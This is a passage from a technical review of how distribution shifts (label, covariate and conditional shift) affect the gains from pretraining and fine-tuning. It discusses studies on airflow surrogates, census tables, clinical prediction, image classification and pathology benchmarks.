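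Usually nobody knows in advance which coefficients have changed. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional Parameter Transfer With Fused-Regularizer*, estimate the source and target coefficients together, with a penalty on the differences between them. The squared error of their target coefficients is at most of order

s log p / (n + N) + min{ h √(log p / n), C²h², s log p / n }

Here p is the number of inputs, s is the number that matter in the target, n and N are the numbers of target and source examples, and h is the sum of the absolute differences between the source and target coefficients. C measures how much the distributions differ in other ways. The first term is the error from estimating what source and target share, and it shrinks as source data grow. The second is the error from estimating how they differ, which extra source data cannot reduce.

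For example, take 1,000 inputs of which 20 matter, 200 target examples, 20,000 source examples and C = 1. Ignoring constants, training on the target alone gives an error of 0.69. If h is 0.5, using the source as well lowers it to 0.10. Once h exceeds about 3.7, the source no longer helps, and the error stays near 0.69 because the last option inside the minimum is the target-only rate. (He and colleagues call the change in coefficients the "parameter contrast" and keep "conditional shift" for other changes in P(y|x), such as a different amount of noise.)

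Chai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SMART Fine-tuning Factor Augmented Neural Lasso*, extend the argument to functions that need not be linear. They freeze the source model and give its prediction to the target model as one more input, so the target data only have to teach the function that turns the old prediction into the new one. Without logarithms and the terms for choosing among many inputs, the error is of order

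(n + N)^(−2γ_S/(2γ_S + 1)) + n^(−2γ/(2γ + 1))

where γ_S describes the source function and γ the function learned on top of it. Simpler functions have larger values. With γ_S = 0.5, γ = 2, a million source examples and 1,000 target examples, the error is about 0.005. If the target function is as complex as the source function, training from scratch would need about 40,000 target examples to match that. If γ is also 0.5, so that the difference is as complex as the original function, the error with 1,000 target examples is about 0.03 with or without the source. Chai and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a better rate under their assumptions.

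Giving the old model's prediction to the new model as an input also helps when the change looks large but is simple. If every high prediction should now be low and every low one high, the new model only has to learn a function of one number. Permuted class labels are similarly simple to correct by reordering the outputs. Practitioners cannot tell from source data alone whether a real change is simple, so they have to assume that it is or test this on labeled target data.

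### New wing shapes and new physics

The airflow study is one of the few that compare, under controlled conditions, a change in the inputs with a change that also affects how inputs relate to outcomes. It pretrained a network on 254,909 simulations of air flowing past one family of wing cross-sections, or airfoils. The inputs are the airfoil's shape, the air speed, the angle of the wing and the Reynolds number, which is the ratio of inertial to viscous forces. The network predicts the velocity and pressure of the air around the airfoil, and the lift follows from the pressure on the airfoil's surface.

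Both target datasets use a new family of airfoils, designed to keep the air close to the surface flowing smoothly for longer. One keeps the source's physics, which treats this layer of air as turbulent from almost the front edge, so only P(x) changes. The other adds a model of where smooth flow turns turbulent. The same airfoil at the same speed and angle then has a different correct answer, so P(y|x) changes too. Speeds, angles and Reynolds numbers cover the same ranges in all three datasets.

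Before fine-tuning, the pretrained network did only slightly better on both targets than predicting zero lift every time. Its average error in lift was 88% of the average size of the lift on the first target and 94% on the second. On unseen airfoils from the source family, its error was only 0.0266, compared with 0.4951 and 0.3300 on the two targets. A network can fail this badly when only the inputs change and the laws that produce the outcomes stay the same.

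The table gives the sample-efficiency gains after fine-tuning, measured by the error in lift on airfoils that were in neither training set. The ranges cover three draws of the target data.

| Target examples | New shapes, same physics | New shapes and new physics |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.25 (3.16–3.38) | 2.58 (2.35–2.81) |
| 5,000 | 1.56 (1.52–1.60) | 1.86 (1.73–2.03) |
| 10,000 | 1.37 (1.18–1.47) | 1.70 (1.58–1.81) |

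With 1,000 examples, pretraining saved more data when the physics stayed the same. By 5,000 examples the order had reversed. (At 10,000, the figure for the new physics averages only two draws. In the other, the control never caught up with the pretrained model, even with all the available data.)

A likely reason, which the experiment did not test directly, is that the features from pretraining can help with new physics only after the network has seen enough examples of it. Between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, the fine-tuned network's error fell by 23% on the target with the old physics, from 0.0377 to 0.0290, and by 30% on the target with new physics, from 0.0457 to 0.0322. The control had an easier task on the target with the old physics and was catching up. With all of the roughly 35,000 target examples, pretraining reduced the error by only 0.0004 on that target, compared with 0.0013 on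 the one with new physics. A conditional shift can therefore make pretraining less useful when the target dataset is small, while leaving it useful at larger dataset sizes than it would otherwise be.

When the physics was unchanged, spreading the 1,000 target simulations over 851 airfoils, instead of running many conditions on a few airfoils, raised the gain from 3.3 to 4.0. With new physics, the gain rose only from 2.6 to 2.7, well within the variation between draws. The source simulations already covered the range of speeds and angles, so the target examples could be used mainly to cover new shapes. But no source simulation included the new physics, so the model needed every target example to help it learn that too.

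Frozen features also carried over well. On the target with unchanged physics, an adapter added to the frozen pretrained network, with 5% as many parameters, achieved 83% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the control when the examples came from few airfoils and 81% when they came from many. On the target with new physics, the reported errors imply 93% and 60%, respectively. Each figure rests on a single draw of the data, so the study cannot show whether new physics requires larger changes to the representation.

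The difference between the two targets at 1,000 examples is also fairly uncertain, with an estimated gap of 0.68 and a 95% interval from 0.03 to 1.25. The gains depend on the method used to interpolate the control's errors between 1,000 and 5,000 examples. Other methods give gains of 2.81 and 2.21, or 4.83 and 3.60, but the order of the two targets is always the same. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* fine-tunes only one architecture, a convolutional U-Net, and none of its targets combines new physics with the old shapes. It therefore measures what new physics adds to a change in shape, and a conditional shift by itself could have a different effect.

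### When frozen features are worse than no pretraining

In the airflow experiments, full fine-tuning always did better than the control. *Residual Feature Integration Is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer* (Xu, Nakada and colleagues, 2025) reports several cases where pretraining did harm. The table shows target accuracy for some of the paper's experiments. The last column shows results for its own method, REFINE, which trains a second network alongside the frozen one.

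| Pretraining data → target data | Target examples | From scratch | Linear probing | LoRA | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 56.6% | 38.9% | 43.1% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels flipped → correct labels | 4,000 | 56.1% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-10 with 80% of labels flipped → correct labels | 4,000 | 56.6% | 19.5% | 22.9% | 56.6% |
| Book reviews → kitchenware reviews | 400 | 71.7% | 66.7% | 67.0% | 72.7% |
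| DVD reviews → electronics reviews | 400 | 68.5% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 70.3% |

The result for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, is weak evidence about models pretrained on large datasets. Pretraining used only 10,000 images (about 100 per class), two and a half times as many as the target set contains. The linear probe in *FACT* was more than twice as accurate on a version of CIFAR-10 with only about 62 labelled images. The network trained from scratch was also much smaller than the pretrained one, so it isn't a strict from-scratch control. The comparison also omits full fine-tuning. The two datasets have different classes, so this is a label-set change.

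The experiments with flipped labels are closer to a pure conditional shift, because the classes and the kind of photographs stay the same. Pretraining still raised accuracy by more than nine points when 40% of the pretraining labels were wrong, but when 80% were wrong, linear probing and LoRA did far worse than training from scratch. If the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other nine classes, the correct label was still the most common one, at 20% compared with about 9% for each of the others. But with only 10,000 images, the network apparently learned features that fitted the noise, and training a new head on 4,000 correct labels could not compensate for them.

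The product reviews are a more natural example. The relation between words and sentiment can change from one product category to another, along with the vocabulary. For instance, "unpredictable" might be praise for a novel but a complaint about a toaster. The losses from linear probing and LoRA were much smaller here, between two and five points.

REFINE combines the frozen features with those of the new network:

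g(x) = u h(x) + v·φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the frozen representation, h is the new network, and training on target data fits h and the weights u and v. If the frozen features are useless, v can go to zero and h can learn the task from the original input, as it would without pretraining. If they are useful, h only has to learn what they miss. An ordinary adapter placed on top of frozen features lacks this fallback because it cannot recover information that the representation has discarded. On the electronics reviews, Xu and colleagues made such an adapter up to 500 times larger, but its accuracy stayed at 65–66%, below the 68.5% achieved by training from scratch.

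Their theory links the benefit to the size of the residual, ρ, which is the part of the target function that the best linear probe leaves unexplained. Ignoring logarithms, the error with n target examples is of order

ρ^(2d/(2β + d)) n^(−2β/(2β + d)) + k/n

for d inputs, smoothness β and k frozen features. With four inputs and a smoothness of about 2, the first term is roughly ρ/√n, so halving the residual helps as much as having four times the target data. If the residual is large, the rate is the same as for training from scratch.

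This guarantee concerns how fast the error falls as the target data grow, so REFINE can still do worse than training from scratch on a particular dataset. It did about two points worse after pretraining on CIFAR-100. The term k/n may partly explain this, because the pretrained network had 2,560 features and there were only 4,000 target examples. The new network also isn't always small, since it had about 5% as many parameters as the pretrained model in the CIFAR experiments but about 97% as many in the review experiments.

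A second network is most clearly useful when the target data include a kind of input that was absent from pretraining. Xu and colleagues used scGPT, a model pretrained on the gene activity of single cells, to identify regions of a human lymph node. The cells' positions matter for this task, but scGPT was pretrained without them. With 1,000 labelled cells, linear probes and adapters had F1 scores between 0.24 and 0.29 (on a scale from 0 to 1). A simple network trained from scratch with the positions scored about 0.47, and adding such a network to the frozen scGPT features raised the score to about 0.52.

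### Tables with missing columns

Missing inputs are a common cause of conditional shift in tabular data, where each example is a row of recorded facts about something like a person or a journey. An image usually contains what a human needs to label it, but a census record leaves out much of what determines a person's income. If the missing factors differ between places, the relation between the recorded facts and income will too.

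Suppose that in some occupation, 80% of fluent English speakers and 30% of other workers earn more than $50,000, and that both figures hold everywhere. If 90% of workers in the occupation are fluent in one place and 20% in another, 75% earn more than $50,000 in the first place and 40% in the second. If the data has no column for language, this difference is a conditional shift. Adding the column makes it a covariate shift, because only the mix of inputs then differs.

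Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied a model trained on Californian census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The model was 10.3 percentage points less accurate in Puerto Rico. Most of the drop came from a change in P(y|x), especially among university graduates in fields such as management, business and education. Adding English proficiency as an input reduced the drop to 2.1 points, but it made no significant difference in South Dakota, so the missing factor has to be found separately for each target population.

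The WhyShift benchmark uses census, taxi and road accident data. Among 169 pairs of source and target in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points, a change in P(y|x) explained more than half of the fall in 87% of cases, though the paper's introduction gives 80%. The method for separating the causes compares how outcomes depend on inputs in the source and in the target, using only inputs common in both, so that a difference cannot come from a change in P(x).

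These percentages are for large drops between places such as US states, and may not apply to other shifts. When the target was the same state seven years later, the change in P(y|x) explained only 13% of a 6.4-point drop. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) found that losses in accuracy were strongly related to changes in the label distribution, P(y). The two findings are compatible because a change in P(y|x) usually also changes P(y). In the disease test example, widening the definition of the illness raised its prevalence from 10% to 21%.

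Target labels are more useful when they come from the part of the population where the relation has changed. Liu and colleagues added 250 labelled examples from Puerto Rico to the Californian training data, chosen either at random or only from the group with the largest change in P(y|x). Across five types of model, the examples from that group generally improved accuracy more than the random ones. However, they needed labelled target data to find the group, and had 4,000 examples from each target for their analysis. A practitioner with only a few hundred labels would have to rely partly on knowledge of the subject to find it.

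A pretrained language model might supply some of the missing context. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) turned each census record into sentences of the form "The [feature name] is [value]" and used a language model with 7 billion parameters to convert the text into 4,096 features. They trained a small network on these features with 20,000 records from one US state, then fine-tuned it with 32 labelled records from another, using 32 more to choose the settings. They repeated this for 7,650 combinations of task, source state and target state.

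Without fine-tuning, a network using the language model's features had a higher F1 score than the same kind of network using the original columns on two tasks, measured on the 500 pairs of states with the largest changes in P(y|x). The gain was 2.4 points for predicting income and 9.9 points for predicting whether people had moved house. For predicting public health insurance, the language model's features lowered the score.

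Fine-tuning on 32 records then raised the health insurance score by 5.4 points on those 500 pairs, compared with 1.2 points on average over all pairs. We would expect this if the labels correct the relation the network learned, since there is more to correct where the relation has changed most. The fine-tuned network also beat XGBoost, a strong method based on decision trees, by 2.2 points. But XGBoost had not trained on the 32 extra records, so this lead doesn't isolate the benefit of pretraining. For income, using all 64 labels to choose the settings worked almost as well as fine-tuning on half of them.

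Zeng and colleagues suggest that the language model's general knowledge makes up for missing columns, so that the relation between features and outcomes differs less from state to state. They did not test this directly. Adding a Wikipedia description of each state's economy improved the fine-tuned network's health insurance predictions by 1.4 points on average but made its predictions of moving house worse. Updating the whole small network worked about as well as updating only a low-rank correction to it, which again suggests that the features and the labels matter more than the fine-tuning method.

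Newer pretrained tabular models such as TabPFN and TabICL take labelled rows as input, so they can make predictions for a new table without changing their weights. They are still vulnerable to shifts. If the labelled rows come from the source, they reflect the old relation between inputs and outcomes, however well the model uses them. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the models' developers assume the labelled rows and the new cases come from the same distribution, which is often untrue. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested recent versions of TabPFN and TabICL on 14 datasets and found that the effects of shift ranged from harmless to catastrophic.

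### Predicting a different clinical outcome

Hospitals often want to predict an outcome that the pretrained model never learned. A model trained to detect one complication from heart and breathing signals may have to predict another at a new hospital, with different patients and equipment. As with conditional shift, the number of labels needed depends on how much of the new outcome the existing features already explain, although this isn't strictly a conditional shift because y is now a different variable. A model trained to predict falling blood pressure should be a good starting point for predicting who will need drugs to raise it, but probably a worse one for predicting kidney injury.

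Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of transfer in *AutoAdapt*, using networks pretrained on intensive care recordings. They adapted the networks to 20 prediction tasks at a new hospital, with 64 patients for each task, half of whom had the event being predicted. They found that no single strategy suited every task. A network specialised for one outcome could transfer well to a related outcome but badly to others. Updating more of the weights could help or lead to overfitting.

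AutoAdapt tries many combinations of pretrained network, fine-tuning method and type of input, then averages their predictions. It gives more weight to combinations that predict held-out patients well or come from related outcomes, and uses a simple default when the evidence is too weak. On six important tasks, it reached an average AUROC of 0.701, compared with 0.656 for the best alternative. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who has the event than to one who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. On all 20 tasks, AutoAdapt averaged 0.686, compared with 0.652 for an earlier method with the same patients.

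These scores are modest, and they are somewhat optimistic because Wang and colleagues developed the method on data from this hospital. The alternatives they list don't include a network trained from scratch on the same recordings, so the comparison shows which way of using pretrained networks worked best, but not how much pretraining helped.

With fewer patients, even choosing a strategy becomes unreliable. In another dataset, MIMIC-IV, each task had only one to six patients with the event available for adaptation. When there are six, moving one from the top of the risk ranking to the bottom lowers the AUROC by 0.17, far more than the difference between most strategies. AutoAdapt still outperformed the alternatives on all six tasks, probably because it also uses information that doesn't require target labels, such as how closely the old and new outcomes are related.

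## Does a change in outcomes do more damage than a change in inputs?

There is a simple argument that a change in outcomes harms a pretrained model more than a change in inputs. A perfect source model remains perfect under covariate shift, because the correct prediction for each input stays the same, but label shift and conditional shift usually change the correct predictions and so cause the model to make errors.

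Suppose the model in the disease test example has learned the source distribution perfectly, and doctors classify a patient as ill when the predicted probability of illness is above 50%. In the source, a patient who tests positive has only a 33% chance of being ill, so the doctors classify everyone as healthy. The table shows how often they are wrong in each target.

| Target | Shift | Source model's error rate | Lowest possible error rate | Avoidable errors (points) |
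|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak | Label shift | 40.0% | 16.0% | 24.0 |
| Specialist clinic | Covariate shift | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0 |
| Wider definition of the illness | Conditional shift | 21.3% | 7.8% | 13.5 |

If a model fits the source perfectly, only the two changes in outcomes cause avoidable errors. Real models are imperfect, especially on inputs that the source rarely or never produces, so this argument works only where the source data cover the target inputs well. In the airflow study, for example, the pretrained network failed on new wing shapes before fine-tuning, even when the physics stayed the same.

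The table also measures the damage before anyone has used a target label. Fifty diagnosed outbreak patients will usually remove all 24 points, because the corrected probability for a positive test only has to exceed 50%. Fine-tuning can even reverse which shift does more damage. Lee and colleagues' image classifier at first did worse with permuted class numbers than with damaged photographs, but it did better with the permuted numbers after the best block was tuned for each.

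A direct test would separately change the class proportions, the input-outcome relation and the inputs, using one pretrained model, the same small number of target examples and a model trained from scratch as a control. No published experiment appears to do this. The evidence comes from theory and from experiments that cover part of the question.

### Does theory rank the shifts?

Some theory favours the claim. The error bound that Chen and Xia derive has roughly this form:

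target error ≤ source error + (a × b × input shift) + (c × conditional shift)

Here a is the fastest rate at which the model's prediction can change with the input, and b and c are the fastest rates at which the loss can change with the prediction and the true outcome, respectively. Pretraining can reduce a by making the model less sensitive to irrelevant changes in the input, such as lighting. Pretraining cannot reduce the conditional term in the same way, because c depends only on the loss function.

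However, this is an upper limit on the error of a model not adapted to the target, and the actual error can be much lower. The bound also doesn't give the number of target labels needed to correct either kind of shift.

People sometimes cite a lower limit on the error as evidence that label shift is especially harmful. It applies to methods that adapt a model without target labels by learning an invariant representation, one whose features have the same distribution in source and target. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove that for two classes

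ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (D_Y − D_Z)²

whenever D_Y is at least as large as D_Z. The left side adds the error rates of one shared classifier on the source and the target. D_Y measures how far apart the class proportions are, and D_Z measures how far apart the feature distributions are.

Both are Jensen-Shannon distances. This distance is the square root of the mean KL divergence of the two distributions from their average. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 to 1.

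In the disease test, 10% of the source population and 40% of the outbreak population are ill, so D_Y = 0.302. If the features match exactly, D_Z is zero and the two error rates must add up to at least ½ × 0.302², or about 4.6 percentage points.

A simpler argument gives a stronger result. If the features match, the classifier labels the same fraction q of people as ill in both places. It must be wrong for at least |q − 10%| of the source and |q − 40%| of the outbreak, so the two error rates add up to at least 30 percentage points. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) makes this argument for two groups of people instead of a source and a target. At least one group must have an error rate of at least half the difference in proportions, which is 15% here. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) also proves that the lower limit on the combined error rises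 as the groups' representations become more alike.

The damage in this example is larger still. The test is positive for 27% of the source and 48% of the outbreak, so the only representation with the same distribution in both is one that ignores the test result. The classifier must then give everyone the same label. The best choice is "healthy", which is wrong for 10% of the source and 40% of the outbreak, a total of 50 points. A classifier that followed the test result would be wrong for 19% and 16%, a total of 35 points.

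Ordinary fine-tuning reduces the error on labelled target examples without forcing such a match. It can also lose accuracy on the source, so the sum of the two errors is not the relevant measure. A head fitted to enough outbreak patients would follow the test result and be wrong for 16% of them, the lowest possible rate. The bound is therefore a good reason to avoid matching features when class proportions differ, but it is not evidence that label shift does lasting damage to a fine-tuned model.

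Matching can fail even when the class proportions are equal. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 belong to class 1. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 belong to class 1. Assigning class 1 to everything between −0.5 and 1.5 classifies all source and target inputs correctly, so this can be a pure covariate shift. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes the distributions match. But each point now belongs to opposite classes in source and target, so any classifier's error rates on the two add up to 100%. The lower bound is zero here, so it can greatly understate the harm.

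They also trained small networks to recognise handwritten and photographed digits while making source and target features hard to tell apart. Target accuracy rose within about ten iterations and then slowly fell, although source accuracy kept improving. The class proportions differed between the datasets, as the theory requires, but so did the images, so either difference could have caused the decline. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from the theory that methods that learn invariant representations are "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. In the benchmark by Garg and colleagues, many such methods did worse than no adaptation when the class proportions changed severely, which supports this conclusion.

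### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Instead of comparing the damage from each shift, one can ask where pretraining provides protection. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, study models that meet a shift after fine-tuning, when people start using them. They begin with a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on data that vary in only some of the possible directions. If the training loss has a minimum, the final weights are

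ŵ = w* + P w₀

where w* depends only on the fine-tuning data, w₀ is the starting weights, and P keeps only the part of w₀ at right angles to all the fine-tuning inputs.

For example, suppose a model uses age and weight, both measured as differences from the average, and every patient in the fine-tuning data has exactly average weight. The coefficient for age ends at the same value whether it started from pretraining or at random, while the coefficient for weight keeps its starting value. The pretrained and randomly initialized models therefore make the same predictions for patients of average weight, no matter how the proportion of ill patients changes. Their predictions can differ only for heavier or lighter patients.

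The theorem assumes that the loss has a minimum, which is often false with small samples. The loss has no minimum if a linear classifier can separate the training examples perfectly, and with 50 examples and 2,048 features it nearly always can. The theorem also assumes that training runs until the weights settle. It is therefore a better guide to fine-tuning on large datasets than to fitting a head on a few dozen examples, where the starting point and stopping time may matter even for familiar inputs.

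The experiments used vision transformers and modified versions of ImageNet. Two shifts introduced nothing new:

- For label shift, half of the 1,000 classes were rare during fine-tuning and common in the test, with a ratio of one to four that then reversed.
- For the spurious tint, half of the fine-tuning images had a colour tint specific to their class and the rest had a random tint. In the test, all tints were random.

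The other two shifts introduced unfamiliar images. In one, the test images had random tints, unlike the fine-tuning images. In the other, the test images were upside down.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured effective robustness, which is how much more accurate a model is on shifted images than models trained from scratch that match its accuracy on unshifted ones. For example, if models trained from scratch that score 70% before a shift usually score 50% after it, a pretrained model that scores 70% before and 58% after has an effective robustness of 8 points. The effective robustness of pretrained models was close to zero under label shift and the spurious tint, but clearly positive for unseen tints and flipped images. The result for label shift changed little when the rare classes became rarer or more common.

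The two pairs of shifts differ in whether the test contains inputs unlike any in the fine-tuning data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that covariate shift and label shift both typically stay within the range of familiar inputs. The results don't show that pretraining protects against changes in inputs but not against changes in outcomes, because the spurious tint is also a change in inputs, as it doesn't affect which object a photograph shows.

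Zero effective robustness under label shift means only that a model's accuracy after the shift is about what one would expect from its accuracy before. It doesn't imply that pretraining is useless or harmful, because a pretrained model may still be more accurate than a from-scratch model both before and after the shift.

More natural shifts gave a similar but less clear result. On sketches of ImageNet objects, the effective robustness of 55 pretrained models varied widely and was very high for some. On ImageNetV2, a close copy of ImageNet, no model's effective robustness exceeded 1.8 points. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then separated the images that resembled ImageNet photographs from those that did not. On sketches and artistic renditions, pretraining helped much more with the dissimilar images, although only 162 sketches were in the similar group. On ImageNetV2 it helped little with either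 group, perhaps because those images are harder rather than truly different.

Pretraining can also make a model worse on unfamiliar inputs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 remained highly sensitive to tennis balls, a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10. A model trained only on CIFAR-10 was not particularly sensitive to them. If tennis balls started to appear in the target images, the pretrained model would be less robust than the model trained only on CIFAR-10.

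### Sixty-four well-chosen examples

If pretraining helps a model handle unfamiliar inputs, the fine-tuning data may not need to cover all of them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this by classifying hair as blond or not blond in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. Of the people pictured there, 24% of women and 2% of men are blond, so a model can use gender to predict hair color and then misclassify blond men.

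Researchers edited photographs of women to change blond hair to brown or black and other hair to blond. The original and edited pictures together formed a dataset of 64 images whose classes differed almost only in hair colour. A CLIP model fine-tuned on these images had high overall accuracy and did much better on its worst group than models trained on all of CelebA, including the same CLIP model. Although the 64 images included no men, it also recognised hair colour in men better than models trained from scratch that had similar accuracy on women. Models trained from scratch needed many more edited images to reach a comparable overall accuracy.

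This is one of the few results with a realistically small fine-tuning set. It suggests that the choice of examples can matter more than their number when a model is pretrained. Balancing the two hair colours among 64 photographs of women also worked, though less well than editing. However, Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose the training settings by averaging results over 32 such datasets, which someone with only 64 labelled images could not do.

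Pretraining and better-balanced data can also correct different mistakes. On satellite images from later years, CLIP pretraining improved robustness, and so did retraining the last layer on data balanced by region. The two methods corrected errors on mostly different images, and using both gave the best result.

### Skewed classes and noisy images

One experiment appears to contradict the claim directly. In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed either the class proportions or the images in a fine-tuning set and measured the effect on accuracy. They generated pictures of cats, dogs and wild animals with normalizing flows, generative models that can calculate the probability of any image they might produce. Because the flows define these probabilities exactly, the best possible classifier is known.

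The classifier was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, according to the paper's appendix. For each shift, Khorasani and colleagues gave it a new head, fine-tuned it on 4,000 images and validated it on another 1,000. They then tested it on 2,000 clean images from the original distribution. The table shows averages over three runs. The noise level is the standard deviation of random noise added to pixel values between −1 and 1.

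| Fine-tuning images | Reported KL divergence | Accuracy on validation images with the same shift | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and clean | 0.0001 | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Classes in the ratio 70:20:10 | 0.293 | 98.8% | 97.4% |
| Noise of 0.05 | 0.0001 | 98.1% | 97.6% |
| Noise of 0.10 | 0.0001 | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| Noise of 0.15 | 0.0001 | 98.0% | 76.9% |

Accuracy stayed between 97.4% and 97.7% for every set of class proportions, while the strongest noise reduced it by 21 points. The main text says the two shifts had a "comparable KL divergence" and concludes that the type of shift matters more than its size.

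The appendix contradicts this, because its formula for the divergence uses only the class proportions, so adding noise to the images has no effect on it. All three noisy datasets have the same divergence as the clean, balanced one, about 0.0001, compared with 0.293 for the most skewed classes. A divergence measured on the images themselves would probably be very large, because each image has almost 200,000 pixel values and each value receives its own noise. The experiment therefore compares a moderate label shift with a change in inputs of unknown size. The paper also reports a weak relation between divergence and lost accuracy (an R² of 0.04), but because its formula ignores the noise, this is little evidence about whether a proper divergence could predict lost accuracy.

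The task also makes label shift look unusually harmless. The best possible classifier is wrong on only 0.23% of the images, so the classes hardly overlap and their proportions hardly affect the right answer. In the disease test, where the classes overlap a lot, a change in proportions causes 24 points of avoidable errors. Label shift also affects predicted probabilities most directly, and errors in those probabilities don't always change accuracy.

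The paper says that noise reduced accuracy because it destroys the features classifiers depend on. But the networks were 98.0% accurate on noisy validation images, so those images still contained enough information to tell the animals apart. The networks failed on clean images, which they had not seen during fine-tuning. This may be because the normalisation layers had adjusted to the noise, though the paper does not test that. The effect also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13 points across the three runs, and milder noise did little harm.

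The noise in this experiment changes P(x|y), but it is still best described as covariate shift, because a noisy picture of a cat remains a picture of a cat. None of the tests changes the relation between images and labels. The experiment also has no from-scratch control for the shifted datasets, so it doesn't show whether pretraining made the networks more or less vulnerable. It does show that a moderate change in class proportions can do much less damage than a severe change in inputs, at least on an easy task.

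### When the relation is the main problem

For tabular data, the claim that a change in outcomes does more damage has stronger evidence if "a change in outcomes" means a new relation between inputs and outcomes. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) studies source models that lose accuracy on real target data. Reweighting the examples to correct for covariate shift or label shift recovered little of the loss, with the label shift correction recovering less than a quarter of it on average. Changing how the model used fewer than a third of the inputs, and sometimes only one, recovered 90% of the loss.

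The comparison somewhat favours the last method because it learns from target outcomes, while the usual correction for covariate shift uses only the inputs. The datasets also contained a natural conditional shift, so they can't be used to estimate how common such shifts are. Still, the finding is consistent with the WhyShift results, in which changes in P(y|x) accounted for most of the large drops in accuracy between places.

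This pattern may be specific to tables, with their missing columns. Zeng and colleagues point out that most shifts in computer vision are changes in the inputs. A researcher using census records and one using photographs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the claim and both be right about their own data.

A few target labels can reduce the damage here too, as Zeng and colleagues found when they fine-tuned on 32 records. None of this shows that a new relation makes pretraining less useful than new inputs do. The airflow study is a more direct test. With 1,000 target examples, pretraining saved less data when both the physics and the wing shapes changed than when only the wing shapes did, but with 5,000 it saved more.

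### When the labels have a new meaning

When the target has new labels, the old head may be useless even though the representation is still good. *PRISM* (Koyun, October 2026), a benchmark of eight pretrained models on microscope images of tissue, provides evidence of this. Each model's representation stayed frozen, and a linear probe trained on labelled source images made predictions for the target without any target labels.

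Some of the tests used lymph node images from five hospitals, labelled as tumour or normal tissue. The hospitals differed in scanners, staining and patients, but they shared one definition of a tumour, and Koyun sampled equal numbers of both classes from each, so this is close to pure covariate shift. Across the 20 ways to train on one hospital and test on another, the models' average AUROC ranged from 0.885 to 0.996.

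Other tests used source and target datasets with different label definitions. In one pair, the source task was to detect tumours in lymph nodes and the target task was to distinguish two kinds of colorectal polyp. Koyun treated one class in each dataset as "positive" so that the same probe could make predictions for both. The average AUROC on these pairs was about 0.50, no better than guessing.

The large gap is real, but the new labels may not explain all of it, because the tissue and the hospital changed too. It is also unsurprising, since a probe trained to detect tumours wasn't trained to rank one kind of polyp above another. This is closer to a change in the label set than to two hospitals grading the same disease on slightly different scales. Relabelling the same images under two definitions would be a cleaner test.

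New target labels can often repair the damage without changing the representation. When the tumour dataset was the target, probes trained on the polyp dataset did no better than guessing. Probes trained on the same frozen features with 1% of the tumour dataset's labels (2,620 images) reached an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.98, so the source head was the main problem.

The number of labels needed varied greatly between tasks. With 696 labels, the models distinguished nine types of colorectal tissue with an AUROC of at least 0.98. With 184 labels for the two kinds of polyp, none of the eight models reached 0.5 on macro-F1, which weights each class equally. This failure may be partly due to the probe's regularisation, which Koyun kept at the same strength for every sample size. With very few labels, the polyp probes assigned over 99% of the images to one class. PRISM includes no model trained from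 scratch for comparison, so it can't show how many labels pretraining saved on any of these tasks.

Extra source data had opposite effects depending on whether the label definitions differed. With more source labels, the probes' calibration on the target got worse in 28 of 32 combinations of model and dataset pair when the definitions differed, but in only 10 of 160 when they were the same. On one pair, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies for a model called UNI rose from 0.225 to 0.439.

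However, the label definition may not be the direct cause. Calibration usually got worse when a probe's AUROC on the target was below about 0.85, even between hospitals with the same definition. Nearly all the exceptions among the hospital pairs came from CLIP, the only model without specialised pretraining on tissue images. More source data seems to make a probe more confident even when what it has learned does not apply to the target, which harms calibration.

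### Which results support the claim?

The claim covers several questions with different answers, and each result bears on only some of them.

| Result | What "a change in outcomes" means | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound by Zhao and colleagues | New class proportions | Only for methods that force source and target features to match. It doesn't apply to ordinary fine-tuning. |
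| Cohen-Wang and colleagues | New class proportions | No. Pretraining added robustness to unfamiliar inputs, but added almost none under label shift or a misleading tint. |
| Khorasani and colleagues | New class proportions | No, for a task with well-separated classes. Strong noise did far more damage, but the sizes of the shifts were not comparable. |
| *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* | A new relation | Yes, for tabular data on which a model has already lost accuracy. |
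| Airflow study | A new relation, together with new inputs | Yes with 1,000 target examples, but no with 5,000 or more. |
| Koyun | New labels | Yes for a head reused without target labels. It doesn't show that the representation is worse. |

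## At what target sample size does pretraining stop paying?

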